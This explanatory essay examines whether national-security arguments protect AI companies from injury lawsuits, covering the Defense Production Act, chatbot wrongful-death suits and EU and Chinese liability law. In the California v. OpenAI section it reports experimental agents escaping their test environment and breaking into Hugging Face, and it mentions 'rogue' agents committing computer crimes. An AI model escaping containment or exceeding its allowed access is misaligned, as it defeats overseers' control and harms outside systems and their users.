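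That may go too far. An order to keep producing glyphosate does not stop a company from warning customers about cancer, so a missing warning does not obviously result from complying with the order. The company could argue that the word "indirectly" covers the missing warning, and a court would have to decide whether it does. *Durnell* made the question less urgent for this product, because the company won on ordinary pesticide law without needing the security order.

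A president could try the same approach with AI. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used the Act under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 also involved the Act, according to the Associated Press explainer *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). If officials had ordered Anthropic to supply a model without its usual limits, the company could have cited section 707 against a lawsuit over harm those limits would have prevented.

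### A model with two kinds of customer

Suppose a company sells the same model to the army for searching maintenance manuals and to the public as a chatbot. A fifteen-year-old with epilepsy, whose medication causes drowsiness, asks the chatbot whether it is safe to skip the pills for a week before exams. The chatbot replies that it is. The teenager has a seizure on a staircase and suffers a brain injury, and the parents sue the company for defective design and failure to warn.

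| Defence | What the company argues | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Government contractor | The army approved the model | The army bought a standard product, and its contract did not stop the company from adding a medical warning to the public chatbot |
| Section 707 | The country's defence depends on the company | No order under the Act led to the advice |
| State secrets | Some of the model's test results are classified | Only the government can claim the privilege, and the parents can rely on the conversation itself |
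| Preemption | Federal AI policy overrides state injury law | Congress has passed no law displacing these claims, and no agency approved the chatbot's warnings |

Different facts would strengthen some of these defences. Suppose the army had required its version to answer every medical question without a caution, because medics in the field need quick answers, and a soldier had followed bad advice. The company would have a decent contractor defence against the soldier's family if it had warned the army about any danger it knew of. It could not use that defence against the teenager's parents, even if it had sold the army's version to the public, because the contract did not require that sale.

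Section 707 would matter more if the government ordered the company to release a chatbot to the public without a particular safeguard. Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department before Fable 5 returned would not qualify, because they came from a dispute over export controls rather than an order under the Defense Production Act.

The state secrets privilege is the most realistic danger for parents suing an AI company over its model's advice about epilepsy. The National Security Agency runs classified tests on frontier models, and the company might argue that the results prove it took care. If the government claimed the privilege over those results, the company could ask the judge to dismiss the case because it could no longer defend itself. The parents would answer that tests of hacking ability have nothing to do with advice about epilepsy. They should win that argument, but a suit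 over a cyberattack would be much harder for victims to bring.

### What chatbot companies argue in court

In the actual chatbot cases, companies rely on ordinary defences. In the best-known early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment bars states from regulating a chatbot's words through injury law. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Conway left room for the speech question to return, so Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents families, read too much into this early ruling when it concluded that the chatbot is a product and that the First Amendment does not apply.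 The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is also a poor fit for chatbots. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

OpenAI's main defences concern causation and duty. It told a California court that ChatGPT did not cause the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, and had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

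A San Francisco court is now handling many of the families' cases together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 by December. One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon. Habib told reporters for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that conversations with ChatGPT persuaded Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

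The most important dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families must show that a defective design caused the harm. If it is a service, as OpenAI maintains, they must also prove that the company was careless. The families say OpenAI's design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Courts will not decide all the claims the same way. In a separate federal case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to wait for the state court. He reasoned that a duty to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and that the risk of a user harming others may differ from the risk of self-harm (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

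State governments have joined the litigation. Kentucky's 2026 suit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes the state attorney general's accusation that the company had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids". Evidence that a company hurried to beat a rival can help the plaintiff because it suggests the company knew it was cutting corners.

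The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October also combined consumer and security harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes claims about suicide, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data, as well as claims about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

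None of the defences reported in these cases relies on national security. Most of the cases have not reached trial, so a company could still raise a national security defence. But companies normally use early motions to present any argument that would end a case quickly, and these companies have already had many chances to do so.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an attack that July in which the company's experimental agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI also told Bonta's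 office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. This claim depends largely on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models and kept them contained. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

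Public nuisance claims against companies have had mixed results. California courts held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate products. OpenAI's situation differs from both because its agents allegedly did the damage themselves, before any customer had bought the model.

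Bonta's suit against OpenAI is a strong counterexample to the idea that security concerns protect AI companies from liability. Bonta argues that OpenAI should be held responsible because the danger extends to anyone who relies on a connected computer. But the suit will not compensate an injured teenager. It seeks an injunction, civil penalties and an order to remove the danger, and it concerns how OpenAI tests models rather than how ChatGPT talks to children.

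Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of the incidents. The federal government could also make it harder for a state to prove its case by claiming the state secrets privilege over any classified material its agencies hold about the attack or the models' abilities.

### Bills that would change who pays

Legislators have proposed both new grounds for suing AI companies and new protections for them. The table gives supporters' main argument for each measure.

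| Measure | Effect on liability | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley | Creates a federal product liability claim against AI companies | Harm to children |
| RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Cynthia Lummis | Protects developers that publish documentation when professionals such as doctors use their tools | Clear rules for professionals, with some mention of American leadership |
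| White House proposals, March 2026 | Stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models | One national framework |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Protects frontier developers that publish safety plans from liability for certain catastrophes | Consistent rules and American leadership |
| California AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Accountability |
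| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Lets injured users sue companion chatbot operators for at least $1,000 per violation | Protection of children |

Supporters of new liability protections for AI companies were more likely to talk about American leadership, while supporters of new grounds for suing them were more likely to talk about children. But the proposed protections are narrower than the rhetoric might suggest. The RISE Act would not protect a company when a teenager asks its chatbot about epilepsy medicine without a doctor involved. The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, covered only disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, so a company could not invoke it after one child's death.

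The White House proposal is the most relevant to consumers, since many people who misuse a chatbot harm someone else. If a man used an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the developer could argue that a state was punishing it for the man's crime. The proposal would help developers less in a suicide case, because the user has usually done nothing unlawful.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mainly for security reasons, and it protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want to extend the protection to 2035 through the annual defence bill, since a stopgap keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026. The law protects only the sharing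 it is meant to encourage, so an AI company that warns others about hackers gets no protection under it if its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### Europe's abandoned directive and its new one

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over AI under national rules on fault. Someone harmed by an AI system often can't see why it produced a result. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed a causal link between the two, which the company could then have tried to disprove.

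The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Some governments and many companies thought the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and new product liability rules. Axel Voss, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on it, blamed industry lobbying. The announcement came in the same week as JD Vance's speech in Paris, which raised suspicions of American pressure. Henna Virkkunen denied this and said the EU wanted to become more competitive. Governments were already deadlocked before the speech, so the timing is weak evidence that concerns about security or rivalry led to the withdrawal.

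The EU kept the revised Product Liability Directive it adopted in 2024. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which matters for companion apps. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, though a later update that substantially changes the software can make it count as a new product.

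The directive contains no exemption for companies that supply the armed forces. If the teenager with epilepsy lived in Ireland and used a chatbot released in January 2027, the army's contract would not protect the company from liability. The directive does provide a defence, similar to section 707, for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. That defence would not apply here because no law requires a chatbot to give bad medical advice.

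The company's best argument would be that the chatbot only gave wrong information. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older rules, the EU Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A columnist had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader was injured. The parents could reply that a newspaper does not compose a personal answer to a child, and that their complaint is about how the software works. No EU court has settled whether that difference is enough to distinguish the chatbot from the newspaper.

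The two directives were meant to protect different people. The product liability rules do not compensate for discrimination alone, so a job applicant rejected by biased software has lost the proposal that would have helped most.

### Fault in the Chinese courts

China regulates chatbots strictly before launch, but its courts have not made providers pay for every mistake. In a judgment reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over a chatbot that gave a user false information about a university. When the user objected, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The judges held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise for the company. They also treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove fault. They found that the company had displayed warnings and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy, and that the user had not shown any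 real loss.

The judges worried that strict liability would hold back the industry, an argument about development rather than national security. They also distinguished ordinary mistakes, which a provider must make reasonable efforts to prevent, from content that the law prohibits, for which its duty is much stricter. Prohibited content includes political material, so the stricter duty applies partly to the content that most concerns the party. It also includes content that encourages suicide, so the family of a teenager harmed by such content would have a stronger case than the student.

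Other users and rights holders have won in court. The Beijing Internet Court held the maker of a companion app liable when users created a virtual version of a well-known public figure without permission. The company said its users had made the character, but the judges found that the app's design and algorithms had encouraged them. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan after its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The company had no complaints channel, gave users no warning about infringement and did not label the images. The 2023 measures on generative AI required all three, so the failure to follow a safety rule became evidence of fault.

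Criminal law can be much harsher. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for producing obscene material for profit. Both appealed. The court punished the developers for what the chatbot wrote but gave users no compensation.

### Has security defeated a consumer claim?

In reported judgments, no court in the United States, the EU or China has rejected a consumer's injury claim against an AI company on national security grounds. The glyphosate order, which concerns a weedkiller, is the closest any government has come to granting such protection. Arguments about national leadership have shaped proposals to limit AI companies' liability, but the companies' defences in court concern speech, causation, duty and the difference between a product and a service.

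This evidence is limited because settlements set no precedent and nobody can count the families whose lawyers advised them not to sue. A Defense Production Act order that covered a public chatbot would be the first real test of whether an AI company can use its strategic importance to gain immunity from liability. Injured users and their families pay for medical care themselves or through insurance until a company settles or a court rules against it.
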